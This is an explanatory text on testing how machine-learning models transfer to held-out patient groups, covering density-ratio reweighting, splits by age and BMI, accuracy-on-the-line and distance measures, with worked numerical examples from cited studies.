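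Berdaweel, Al-Azzam and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning*, found a gap that may be of this kind. A person has metabolic syndrome if they have at least three of five signs: a large waist, high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol, high blood pressure and high blood glucose. The study covered 1,674 patients in Jordan, 65% of whom had the syndrome. The models used 12 characteristics that need no laboratory test, such as age, weight, BMI and exercise.

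| BMI | AUC of the decision-tree model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 0.694 | 0.629–0.760 |
| 25 to 29.9 | 0.747 | 0.705–0.785 |
| 30 or more | 0.592 | 0.543–0.639 |

Every round of training included people from all three BMI groups, so the low score at a BMI of 30 or more cannot be due to leaving that group out of training. Berdaweel and colleagues suggest that body measurements may give less information in people who already have obesity, because most of them have excess fat. They add that their data cannot confirm this and that they did not design the study to compare groups.

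The spread of risk within a group matters more than its range of BMI values. The group from 25 to 29.9 has the narrowest range but the highest AUC, possibly because risk changes quickly between 25 and 30 and then levels off. In the same study, AUC was highest in the oldest patients, at 0.738 for those aged 60 and over and 0.677 for those under 45. If a model trained only on younger patients scored 0.69 on the older group, it would seem to transfer well, even though excluding older patients from training might have lowered its AUC by 0.05.

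### Reweighting by the density ratio

If a group is rare in training but not absent, researchers can give its members more weight. The correct weight under covariate shift is the density ratio, which is the formula that earlier converted a model's errors in one population into its expected error in another:

weight(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_new(x) and p_train(x) are the densities of the inputs x in the new population and in the training population. Estimating each density separately is difficult when there are many inputs. Dockès and colleagues describe an easier method. Researchers pool people from both populations and train a classifier to predict which population each person came from. Then

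weight(x) = P(new | x) / P(train | x) × (number from training / number from new population)

At the clinic, 60% of patients are over 60, compared with 10% in the training population. If 800 training patients are pooled with 200 clinic patients, the pool contains 200 people over 60, of whom 120 come from the clinic, so a good classifier gives each person over 60 a 60% probability of being a clinic patient. The weight for a training patient over 60 is then 0.6 / 0.4 × 800 / 200 = 6. The same calculation gives 0.44 for younger patients. The method needs only inputs from the clinic, not outcomes. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* used such weights to adapt readmission models from one hospital site to another.

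Reweighting makes the training data less informative overall. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 800 training patients it is 212, because 80 older patients have most of the total weight.

Whether reweighting helps depends on the model. A straight line cannot fit a curved relation everywhere, so giving more weight to older people improves the fit where the clinic needs it. A flexible model may already fit both age groups, in which case reweighting only reduces the effective amount of training data. In the smoking experiment, Dockès and colleagues found that reweighting improved a linear model under an age shift but worsened a more flexible decision-tree model. The flexible model was more accurate than the linear one in every comparison.

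Reweighting can't help after a hard split, because the training data contain nobody from the held-out group. In Cai and colleagues' employment models, reweighting raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80% when the training data overrepresented people up to 25 but still included older people. When the training data contained nobody over 25, Cai and colleagues concluded that improving the model would probably require data from older people.

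### Dividing a drop into parts

The same weights can show how much of a drop comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the relation of outcome to inputs. The method of Cai and colleagues compares the two populations on a "shared" distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

p_shared(x) is proportional to p_train(x) × p_new(x) / (p_train(x) + p_new(x))

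Suppose the dosing model's error in the training population is 10% for younger people and 20% for older people, and at the clinic it is 12% and 25%. Under the formula, 23.6% of the shared distribution is over 60. The average error then changes in three steps.

| Mix of ages | Errors by age group | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training population | Training population | 11.0% | – |
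| Shared | Training population | 12.4% | 1.4 |
| Shared | Clinic | 15.1% | 2.7 |
| Clinic | Clinic | 19.8% | 4.7 |

The 2.7-point change comes from a change in how the outcome relates to the inputs, because the mix of ages stays the same in that step. The 1.4-point and 4.7-point changes come from changes in the mix of ages.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known cause. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Using the method, they attributed a substantial part of the drop to conditional shift, a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. The missing education data had caused this shift, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, which removed most or all of the loss.

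The method is less informative after a hard split, which leaves a whole group out of training. When training included only people up to age 25, the method attributed most of the drop in performance to a change in the inputs. But the training and test populations overlap only up to that age, so the method counts errors on older people as an effect of the inputs, whatever their cause.

Later methods give more detail. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) does so without requiring precise knowledge of the causal relationships between variables, but it assumes that the two populations overlap and does not cover AUC. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups in which performance falls sharply, then for variables that could explain the fall. Users must choose the minimum subgroup size and the minimum shift of interest in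 advance, which limits the search to differences that matter in practice.

### How common conditional shifts are

A changed relation between inputs and outcomes seems to be common in tabular data about people. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on naturally occurring shifts in five datasets, now known as the WhyShift benchmark. They found that changes in this relation, called conditional shifts, were the most common type. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts such data with images, where people tend to label similar pictures the same way wherever the pictures come from.

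Five datasets are too few to estimate how often an age or BMI split has this problem. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model fails on older patients only because their inputs are new.

### Why a gap needs a causal explanation

Even the best possible model can score differently in different groups. Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways groups can differ and showed that the explanation for a gap in scores depends on the causal relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

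Suppose high blood pressure causes strokes, older people have higher blood pressure, and the risk at a given blood pressure is the same at every age. If a model predicts strokes from blood pressure alone, the gap between age groups disappears when researchers compare people with the same blood pressure. Now suppose an infection causes a fever, and the infection is more common in older people but causes the same fever at every age. If a model predicts infection from temperature, the gap remains when researchers compare people with the same temperature, but disappears when they compare infected people with infected people and uninfected people with uninfected people. Researchers cannot tell from the size of the gap which comparison is right.

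Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population to have the same distribution of inputs as one group, then comparing the model's scores on the two. If a gap remains for a model that doesn't receive the group variable, the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between the groups. They tested this on US census data with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in inputs accounted for more of the gaps when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

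If no gap remains, the model may still be bad. Under covariate shift, even a very inaccurate model passes the test as long as it is equally inaccurate for people with the same inputs in both groups. The test also has little value when the inputs reveal who belongs to the group. For example, if the group is people over 60 and the model receives age, the weight is the same for every member and zero for everyone else, so the controlled comparison is between the group and itself and always finds no gap.

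### Why regressing out age does not help

If age causes the problem, researchers may try to remove it from the data by "regressing it out". They predict each input from age and give the model only the remainder, which is the actual value minus the predicted value.

Dockès and colleagues simulated a disease that becomes more common with age. Each person had two measurements, which changed with age and were slightly different in people with the disease. A flexible model trained on the original measurements still worked well in a new population that was older than the training population. After the researchers regressed age out of the measurements, both the flexible model and a linear one performed poorly in both populations.

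Regressing age out of the measurements fails because age is related to both the measurements and the disease. Removing everything in the measurements that age can predict also removes much of what distinguishes healthy people from sick ones. In the smoking experiment, the procedure also worsened predictions for every model and every combination of young and old samples. Regressing out a covariate can be appropriate in a study of what causes a disease, but a prediction model can use any stable association, causal or not.

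Methods that train a model to ignore the difference between populations have a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues examined one that trains a neural network to represent satellite images so that a classifier cannot tell the training images from the new ones. The method reduced the loss from a shift in the representation but increased the loss from a changed relation between representation and outcome. It was no more accurate on the new images than ordinary training.

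### Predicting the shift that covariates do not explain

Researchers usually have no outcomes from a new population before they use a model there, so they cannot measure a conditional shift directly. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) asked whether the observed shift in covariates indicates how large the conditional shift is. They used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. They studied the effect measured in each experiment, not the error of a prediction model.

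The researchers used each site's results to predict the results at the other sites, adjusting for covariates such as age, gender and education. If these covariates had accounted for all the differences between sites, about 95% of the 95% prediction intervals would have contained the actual result. Fewer did, and for some hypotheses the adjustment reduced the share further. Even with a shared protocol, the sites differed in ways the recorded covariates did not capture.

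Jin and colleagues propose using the covariates to predict how large the unexplained shift might be. They measure the covariate shift as

covariate shift = √( average over covariates of [ (difference in means) / (standard deviation) ]² )

and divide the unexplained shift in the result by the standard deviation of what the covariates leave unexplained. On these scales, the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. For example, if two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in age and 0.1 in education, the covariate shift is 0.22. If the unexplained part of an outcome has a standard deviation of 10 units, the outcome's average should shift by at most about 2.2 units beyond what age and education explain. Intervals based on this rule reached 95% coverage in most cases, and they were much narrower than intervals that assume the worst possible shift.

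The rule is justified in theory if the populations differ because of many small, random influences, since these should affect measured and unmeasured properties about equally. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which researchers deliberately recruit different people, such as students at one site and middle-aged people at another. An age threshold is also a deliberate difference, so the rule cannot be relied on for a group held out by age.

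Data from outside medicine also suggest that a larger change in the inputs does not always come with a larger conditional shift, which is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from towers that record the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air. It splits them in three ways, holding out later years, randomly chosen sites, or the 40 hottest sites. A classifier was worst at distinguishing training inputs from test inputs when the split was by year, and best when it was by temperature. But for water loss from soil and plants, the conditional shift was larger in the split by year than in the split by random sites, even though the inputs had changed less.

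## How does the choice of split change the conclusion?

Different splits of one dataset can support opposite conclusions about the same kind of model. A model trained on younger people may predict well for older people even if one trained on older people predicts badly for younger people. Moving the age threshold can also turn an apparent success into a failure. In the propofol experiment, the neural network had the best score on a random test set but the worst score on a held-out group.

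### Younger to older, or older to younger

Griffin, Gohil and colleagues (2026), in *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*, tested how well models transfer from younger to older people and from older to younger, using data from 25,170 UK Biobank participants aged 47 to 83. They combined 30 cognitive measures into one score per person and predicted it from 1,439 measurements of brain structure, such as the thickness of a part of the cortex. They split the participants at the median age, then trained models on people from the younger half, the older half or a mixture of both, using training sets of equal size. They tested every model on new people from both halves. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

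| Training data | Tested on younger half | Tested on older half |
|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Older half | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Both halves | 0.089 | 0.091 |

The model appeared to transfer across ages almost perfectly when trained only on the younger half, but the correlation fell by about a fifth when it was trained only on the older half. Leaving younger people out of training lowered the correlation for them by 0.030, while leaving older people out did not lower it for them.

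All of these correlations are weak. At a correlation of 0.10, the predictions account for about 1% of the variation in scores. A correlation measured on half the participants has a standard error of about 0.009, so the slight advantage of the younger-trained model among older people could be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues give a much narrower interval for this advantage, but it reflects only the variation between repeated divisions of the same people. The loss of 0.030 in the other direction is harder to attribute to chance.

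Griffin and colleagues suggest that data from older people may be noisier or more varied, for example because more of them have diabetes or heart disease. Models trained on the older half needed stronger regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients to limit overfitting. Noise alone can make a model trained on one half better than a model trained on the other. Suppose an input affects the outcome equally at all ages, but older people's outcomes scatter four times as widely around that relation. With equal numbers of people in each half, the typical error in the estimated effect is then four times as large for the older half, so the model trained on younger people predicts better in both halves.

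Noise is probably only part of the explanation. If the relation between brain structure and cognition were the same in both halves, replacing younger training data with older data should reduce the correlation by roughly the same proportion in both test groups. Instead, the correlation fell by 30% among younger people and 9% among older people, which suggests that the relation also changes with age.

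The choice of score also matters, because a correlation does not change if every prediction for older people is too high by the same amount. Griffin and colleagues also removed the linear effect of age from the brain measurements and the cognitive score before fitting the models. Their result is therefore about differences between people of similar age, and a model that has to predict older people's actual scores could transfer less well.

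### Two earlier tests of direction

In *Frontal electroencephalogram based drug, sex, and age independent sedation level prediction*, Ramaswamy, Kuizenga and colleagues (2020) trained models to tell from electrical brain activity whether a person was awake or sedated. They used 204 recordings from 66 healthy volunteers given propofol or other sedatives. They trained on one age band at a time and tested on all three. The table shows the AUC for each pair of training and test bands.

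| | 18–35 | 35–50 | 50–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 35–50 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50–70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

AUC was 0.88 or 0.89 when the model was trained and tested on the same band, and between 0.73 and 0.83 otherwise. The table is evidence of a loss between bands, but it doesn't show which direction is worse, because Ramaswamy and colleagues do not label whether the rows or the columns are the training bands. If the rows are, a model trained on the oldest band did better on the youngest (0.78) than the reverse (0.73). If the columns are, the two scores are swapped.

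Some of that loss may not be due to age. The volunteers supplied about three recordings each, and the main text describes leaving out one recording at a time, although a figure caption refers to leaving out one subject. If a person's other recordings stayed in the training data, the model was tested on someone it had already learned from, which inflates the scores within a band but not those between bands.

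Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, tested both directions on CT scans of the abdomen. Their models outlined organs, and they trained one on people under 50 and another on people over 70, with equal numbers of scans. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect outline scores 1. For each test group they calculated

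gap = (score after training on the other group − score after training on the same group) / (average of the two scores) × 100%

The gap is close to the amount by which excluding a group from training worsens the outlines, but with the sign reversed, so a negative gap means the outlines got worse. Čevora and colleagues repeated the experiment in two public datasets, TotalSegmentator and AMOS.

| Organ | Under 50, TotalSegmentator | Over 70, TotalSegmentator | Under 50, AMOS | Over 70, AMOS |
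|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Left kidney | 1.65 | −1.67 | 1.04 | −0.25 |
| Liver | −0.87 | 0.18 | −0.72 | −0.67 |
| Pancreas | 1.11 | 3.10 | 0.44 | −1.99 |

For the left kidney, the model trained only on people over 70 produced better outlines for younger people, and Čevora and colleagues found the difference statistically significant in both datasets. In the brain study, by contrast, younger people needed a model trained on people their own age. For the pancreas, leaving people over 70 out of training seemed to improve their outlines in one dataset and worsen them in the other. Many of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but they don't support a general rule that models transfer better from young to old.

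Čevora and colleagues propose that the result depends on how varied the training organs are, and that age is only a rough guide to this variation. If the kidneys of people over 70 differ more in size, they may cover most of the sizes found in younger people, while younger people's kidneys cover fewer of the sizes found in older people. In a similar comparison by sex, the men's kidneys in TotalSegmentator varied more in volume than the women's, with a standard deviation of 80 ml against 69 ml. Leaving men out of training reduced the score for men's left kidneys by about 6%, but leaving women out did not reduce the score for women's. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because men's and women's scans can differ in other ways.

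### "Children" and "infants" give opposite results

An average over a wide held-out group can hide a failure in a small part of it. In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) trained three kinds of model to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images. They trained the models on images from more than 10,000 examinations of adults and tested them only on images from children.

| Age group | Test images | Dice coefficient |
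|---|---|---|
| Infants (under 1) | 304 | about 0.84–0.85 |
| Toddlers (1–2) | 442 | above 0.90 |
| Pre-school children (3–5) | 702 | above 0.90 |
| School-age children (6–12) | 1,982 | above 0.90 |
| Teenagers (13–18) | 2,366 | above 0.90 |

Every child is outside the age range of the training data. A researcher who set the threshold at 18 and averaged over all children would find that the models transfer well, because infants supply only 5% of the test images. If the other groups average 0.91, including the infants lowers the overall score by 0.003. With the threshold at one year, the same researcher would find a clear failure for infants. Both results are correct, but the second is the one relevant to a hospital that treats newborns.

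### Choosing the group after seeing the scores

Fischer and Özkan Elsen first measured the scores in all five age groups. They then called infants the out-of-distribution (OOD) group because scores had fallen there, and treated the other children as close to in-distribution. Defining OOD by low scores makes the claim that the models do badly on OOD patients true by definition. If OOD instead means "from a different distribution than the training data", toddlers and teenagers are OOD too, and the models handled most OOD children well.

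Choosing the worst of several groups also exaggerates the drop, as Lum and colleagues showed for small groups. Here the exaggeration is probably slight. Each examination supplies two images, so the 304 infant images come from about 152 examinations. If scores vary between examinations with a standard deviation of 0.10, the worst of five equally good groups of this size would fall about 0.01 below the true average by chance, compared with the observed drop of about 0.06.

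It is less certain that the drop comes from training only on adults. Fischer and Özkan Elsen point out that all three kinds of model did worse on infants, and they attribute this to the difference in anatomy. But infants' hearts may be harder to outline whatever the training data. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how well a model does on infants when they are included in training and when they are left out.

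The choice of group can distort claims about how OOD patients differ from other patients more than it distorts later comparisons between the three models on infants, because the scores of all three had fallen by about the same amount. To guard against this, researchers can choose the group by heart size or another measurement that does not depend on the scores, or they can find the worst group in one half of the test data and report its score in the other half.

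### Moving the threshold in the test data

Researchers can also move the cutoff for the test group after training. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, models trained only on children did badly on datasets that included adults. When the researchers restricted the test sets to patients under 16, the same models had AUCs above 0.75.

The test patients still came from other countries and studies, so the improvement suggests that age caused much of the original failure. The adults were not simply harder to diagnose, since a model trained on both children and adults from the dataset with the lowest AUC (0.547) reached 0.89 on that dataset.

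The form of the model makes this kind of failure likely. The models were logistic regressions on age, white blood cell count and platelet count, in which each extra year multiplies the odds of dengue by the same factor. If that factor were 1.1, the odds would rise 2.6-fold between the ages of 5 and 15, which may fit the children well, but 117-fold between 15 and 65. Support vector machines, a more flexible type of model, were less sensitive to the difference in age range.

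Restricting the ages did not make the predicted risks accurate. The share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% in one dataset to 61% in another. If a model trained where 61% have dengue gives a patient a 50% risk, the correct risk for the same patient where 16% have dengue is about 11%, assuming the disease looks the same in both places. This error does not affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model orders patients. So even with the ages matched, one could conclude from the AUC that the model transfers and from the predicted risks that it does not.

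### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often also want to know whether the model that does best on a random test set will do best on a new population. In 2021, Miller and colleagues argued that it usually will. They compared many image models and found that accuracy on new data from the training distribution predicts accuracy on out-of-distribution data almost perfectly. This pattern became known as "accuracy on the line".

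The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which replaces each accuracy by the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The claim is then that

probit(OOD accuracy) = slope × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + intercept

with the same slope and intercept for every model. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, a model with an in-distribution accuracy of 84.1% has an OOD accuracy of 69.1%, and one with 97.7% has 90.3%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays better. According to Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, researchers found such lines on a wide range of benchmarks, including the held-out subclasses of BREEDS.

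If this always held, nobody would need a held-out group to choose between models. Many researchers also took it as evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but does not hold elsewhere. For example, if most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model can do well on those photographs by recognising furniture.

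### A curve between common and rare groups

Liang and colleagues found that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is nonlinear when the two populations differ in their mix of groups. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. They used a soft split, in which 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the OOD test set contained equal numbers of both.

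When the models' accuracy on the minority group was plotted against their accuracy on the majority group, the points lay along a curve that the paper calls a "moon shape". The curve was more pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious correlation, and strengthening the correlation in a controlled experiment made it more pronounced still. Along some parts of the curve, models that were more accurate on the majority were consistently less accurate on the minority.

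The choice of split can reverse a ranking of models, for example when most patients are 60 or younger and the rest are over 60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy up to 60 | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy over 60 | 60% | 40% |
| Random test set (10% over 60) | 87% | 89.5% |
| New clinic (50% over 60) | 75% | 67.5% |

Model B performs better than the alternative on the random test set but worse at the clinic. Older people have little influence on the random test set's average, so a model can improve that average by relying on a pattern that holds only for younger people.

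Errors in the training labels can also break the usual relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was related to the digit. The researchers added wrong labels to the training data and tested the models on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and digit. Higher in-distribution accuracy no longer went with higher OOD accuracy. The usual relation returned when the training labels were correct, or when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong ones. Hospital records contain wrong diagnoses too, so the relation may be less dependable there than on carefully labelled benchmarks.

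### Subsets where the ranking reverses

Across models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can be positively correlated on a whole test set but negatively correlated on much of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections and the 71,433 OOD images from a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full OOD set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total.

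They found the subset with an algorithm that searches for the images on which the correlation is lowest. They used some models for the search and others to measure the correlation, so the result isn't specific to the models used in the search. On random subsets, the correlation stayed strongly positive. On the images that models most often got wrong, it was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

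The largest such subset was 6% of the out-of-distribution images in a test on sketches of objects, about half of the comments in a test on toxic language, and three-quarters of the chest X-rays. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data (*Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from her department, MIT EECS).

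That is possible, but a negative correlation does not show it, or show that the better models do much harm. Suppose model A is correct on 80% of the subset and 50% of the remaining images, and model B on 78% and 90%. If the subset contains 77% of the images, B is more accurate overall, 81% to 73%, although it is slightly less accurate on the subset. Many pairs like this would produce a strongly negative correlation on the subset, but B would still be the sensible choice for most purposes. A hospital needs to know how many points of accuracy a patient group loses, which the correlation does not measure.

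The subsets are also hard to use in advance, because the search requires the correct diagnosis for every OOD image and a doctor cannot tell whether a new patient belongs to the subset. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could partly describe the subset from patient records. Some abnormalities of the lining of the lungs were more common in the subset than in the full test set (68% compared with 61%), and the subset had a different mix of sex and race. Most of the other datasets have no such records. Doctors can recognise the members of a group defined by age and BMI, though such a group may be a less efficient way to find reversals.

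### When to trust a ranking from a random split

A random split is a reasonable way to discard poor models. In many datasets, models' scores on a random split and on a held-out group have fallen along a line, and a model that predicts badly for ordinary patients rarely predicts well for unusual ones. A random split also uses no information about the held-out group, so that group can still be used for a fair final test.

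The case is weaker when the leading models have similar scores or work in different ways. Most of the evidence for the line comes from models that learn everything from the same training data. The hybrid model in the propofol experiment also contained equations from earlier volunteers, so there was no reason to expect it to lie on the same line as a purely learned network. Salaudeen and colleagues found something similar with image models that had not trained on their datasets, which had strongly positive correlations of at least 0.62 even on the selected subsets.

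A random split can also give a high score to a model that has learned nothing useful. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays, using only properties of the image files, such as their dimensions and compression settings. When they split the official training data at random, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992, where 0.5 is chance. On the official test set, it scored 0.496.

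Presumably the files of healthy and sick children had been processed differently, and the official test files did not share this pattern. Large networks that received the images scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the official test set. A researcher who pooled all the files and split them at random might therefore prefer a model that was never given the lung images.

I should not judge a ranking of models by one split alone, but using the held-out group to choose the best model creates a different problem.

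### Selecting a model on the held-out group

If researchers try many models on the held-out group and report the best score, that score no longer estimates performance on an unfamiliar population. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) documented this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, using a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers changed how often each answer was correct between training and test, so that a model that ignored the image and repeated common answers would fail. For example, if "yes" was the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" was usual in the test.

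The benchmark had no separate data for choosing a model's settings, so most researchers used the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. Teney and colleagues showed how misleading the resulting scores could be by writing a program that ignores the image and guesses at random, giving rare training answers a high probability and common ones a low probability. It answered 83% of yes-or-no questions in the OOD test correctly, while the best published method they list reached 73%. On new questions from the training distribution, it was correct on 55%, compared with 79% for an ordinary model.

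Suppose people over 60 need 20% less of a drug than younger people, and researchers adjust a correction factor until the model does well on the over-60 test group, which happens at about 0.8. The model then has a good out-of-distribution score, but it gives younger people 20% too little and has learned nothing that would help with another unfamiliar group.

Choosing the model with the best score also tends to overstate its performance, because the best score is partly luck. In the example of 52 doubly shifted patients, the average error had a standard error of 2.8 points. If 20 equally good models had independent chance deviations of this size, the best-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it is. The real effect would be smaller, because models tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors, but it grows with the number of models.

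Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, because a gain on one often comes with a loss on the other. To choose settings without using the held-out group, researchers can imitate the shift within the training population. If the training data stops at age 60, they could train candidate models on people up to 50 and compare them on people aged 51 to 60. They would then retrain the best one on everyone up to 60 and test it once on people over 60. This method assumes that the shift past age 50 resembles the shift past age 60, which may be wrong.

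### The dispute over validating maps

Ecologists have argued for years about whether random splits are too easy or separated splits too hard. They measure a quantity such as soil carbon or forest biomass at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Under a random split, most test sites are close to a training site, and nearby sites tend to be alike, so some ecologists consider the resulting accuracy too optimistic. They prefer spatial cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out whole areas.

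Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject that remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is an average over all the places on it, and many of those places may be close to a measured site. A test that uses only distant places can therefore make the map look less accurate than it is.

Each side can be right about a different map. Suppose the error is 10 units when the nearest training site is 0.2 km away, 15 at 2 km and 25 at 20 km.

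| Where the sites are | Typical distance on the map | Actual error | Random split | Split by area (20 km apart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In tight clusters, 0.2 km apart | 20 km | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Spread evenly, 2 km apart | 2 km | 15 | 15 | 25 |

The random split is far too optimistic for the first map, and the split by area is far too pessimistic for the second. The distance between training and test sites should resemble the distance between the training sites and the places where people will use the predictions. R-bloggers' *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), a speaker's summary of a conference talk, says this gap is often crucial to whether a model can be trusted.

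Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report general agreement that the ideal test uses an independent probability sample of the area to be mapped, meaning sites chosen at random with known probabilities. Researchers still disagree about the best method when no such sample exists, as is common.

### Matching the split to the intended use

For a medical model, the equivalent of that ideal sample is a random selection of the patients doctors will use it for, with recorded outcomes. Without such data, researchers can split the data they have so that the test imitates the intended use.

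| Intended use | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| Similar patients at the same hospital, all ages in training | Random split by patient, with errors reported by age and BMI |
| Older patients, after training on a trial that excluded them | Hard split at the trial's age limit |
| A clinic where older patients are more common than in training | Random split, with test errors reweighted to the clinic's mix |
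| Patients who are both older and heavier, with each single shift in training | Combination hold-out |
| A hospital that supplied no training data | Hold out whole hospitals |

Holding out everyone over 60 can make the test harder or easier than the real task. It is harder if the final model will train on patients of all ages. It may be easier if the final model will train only on people up to 60 and then serve a nursing home, because most of the held-out hospital patients could be in their sixties, younger than most nursing home residents.

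A model's average error beyond the age limit depends on the ages of the patients tested, so it helps to report the error for each age band separately. Suppose the error is 12% at ages 61 to 70, 18% at 71 to 80 and 30% above 80. If 70%, 25% and 5% of a hospital's patients over 60 fall in these bands, their average error is 14.4%. In a nursing home where the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, it is 19.8%. The hospital's average would understate the nursing home's error by more than five percentage points, but each institution could calculate its own average from the errors for the three bands.

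## Why should error grow with distance from the training population?

In the nursing home example, the dosing error rose from 12% at ages 61 to 70 to 30% above 80. Two effects make such a rise likely. A model estimates its coefficients from a limited number of people, so the coefficients contain some error, which changes predictions more for people far from the average. A model with the wrong mathematical form can also be nearly right within the range of the training data and increasingly wrong beyond it. But both effects depend on the model and the outcome as well as on distance, so some errors stay small far from the data and others are large at its edge.

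### Distance when age and BMI are correlated

Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average person, in standard deviations and corrected for correlation between covariates. Let z1 and z2 be a person's age and BMI, in standard deviations from their averages in the training population, and let ρ be the correlation between them there. Then the distance D is given by

D² = (z1² − 2ρ × z1 × z2 + z2²) / (1 − ρ²)

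The same formula can be written as

D² = z1² + (z2 − ρ × z1)² / (1 − ρ²)

The first term is the distance in age. The second depends on how unusual the person's BMI is for that age, because if average BMI changes linearly with age, it is ρ × z1 for people of age z1.

If the correlation between age and BMI is 0.5, people two standard deviations above the mean age have an average BMI one standard deviation above the population mean. Someone of that age whose BMI is either at the population mean or two standard deviations above it is one standard deviation from this expected value, which gives a distance of √(4 + 1/0.75) = 2.31. Someone equally old whose BMI is two standard deviations below the population mean is three from the expected value, which gives a distance of 4.0. If age and BMI are jointly normal, about 7% of the population is further out than 2.31, but only one person in 3,000 is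 further out than 4.0.

| Correlation | Old, average BMI | Old and heavy | Old and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.10 | 3.38 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 2.17 | 5.16 |

When the correlation between age and body mass index is above 0.5, a person who is both old and heavy is nearer to the training population than a person who is only old. So a person who is shifted on both variables is not always further away than a person who is shifted on one.

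The means, standard deviations and correlation have to come from the people who remain in training after the split. At the hospital with a mean age of 52 and a standard deviation of 16, an 84-year-old is two standard deviations above the mean. Excluding everyone over 60 lowers the mean to 43.9 and the standard deviation to 11.2, which puts the same person 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. A combination hold-out lowers the correlation, which moves people shifted in both age and body mass index further from the training population, as in the top row of the table.

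### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction error

Mahalanobis distance is measured from a single centre, so it misses gaps within the training data. If the training data cover ages 20 to 39 and 50 to 60, a 45-year-old can be close to the average age even though everyone in the data is at least five years older or younger. Measuring the distance to the nearest person in the training data reveals this gap.

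Distance to the nearest training record fails as a measure when that record is a stray. One 85-year-old in the training data gives every 84-year-old a close neighbour, but a model can learn little from one person. Averaging the distance to several neighbours helps, and so does estimating how densely the training data fill each region. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, used density this way and treated the sparsest tenth of the training points as the start of extrapolation.

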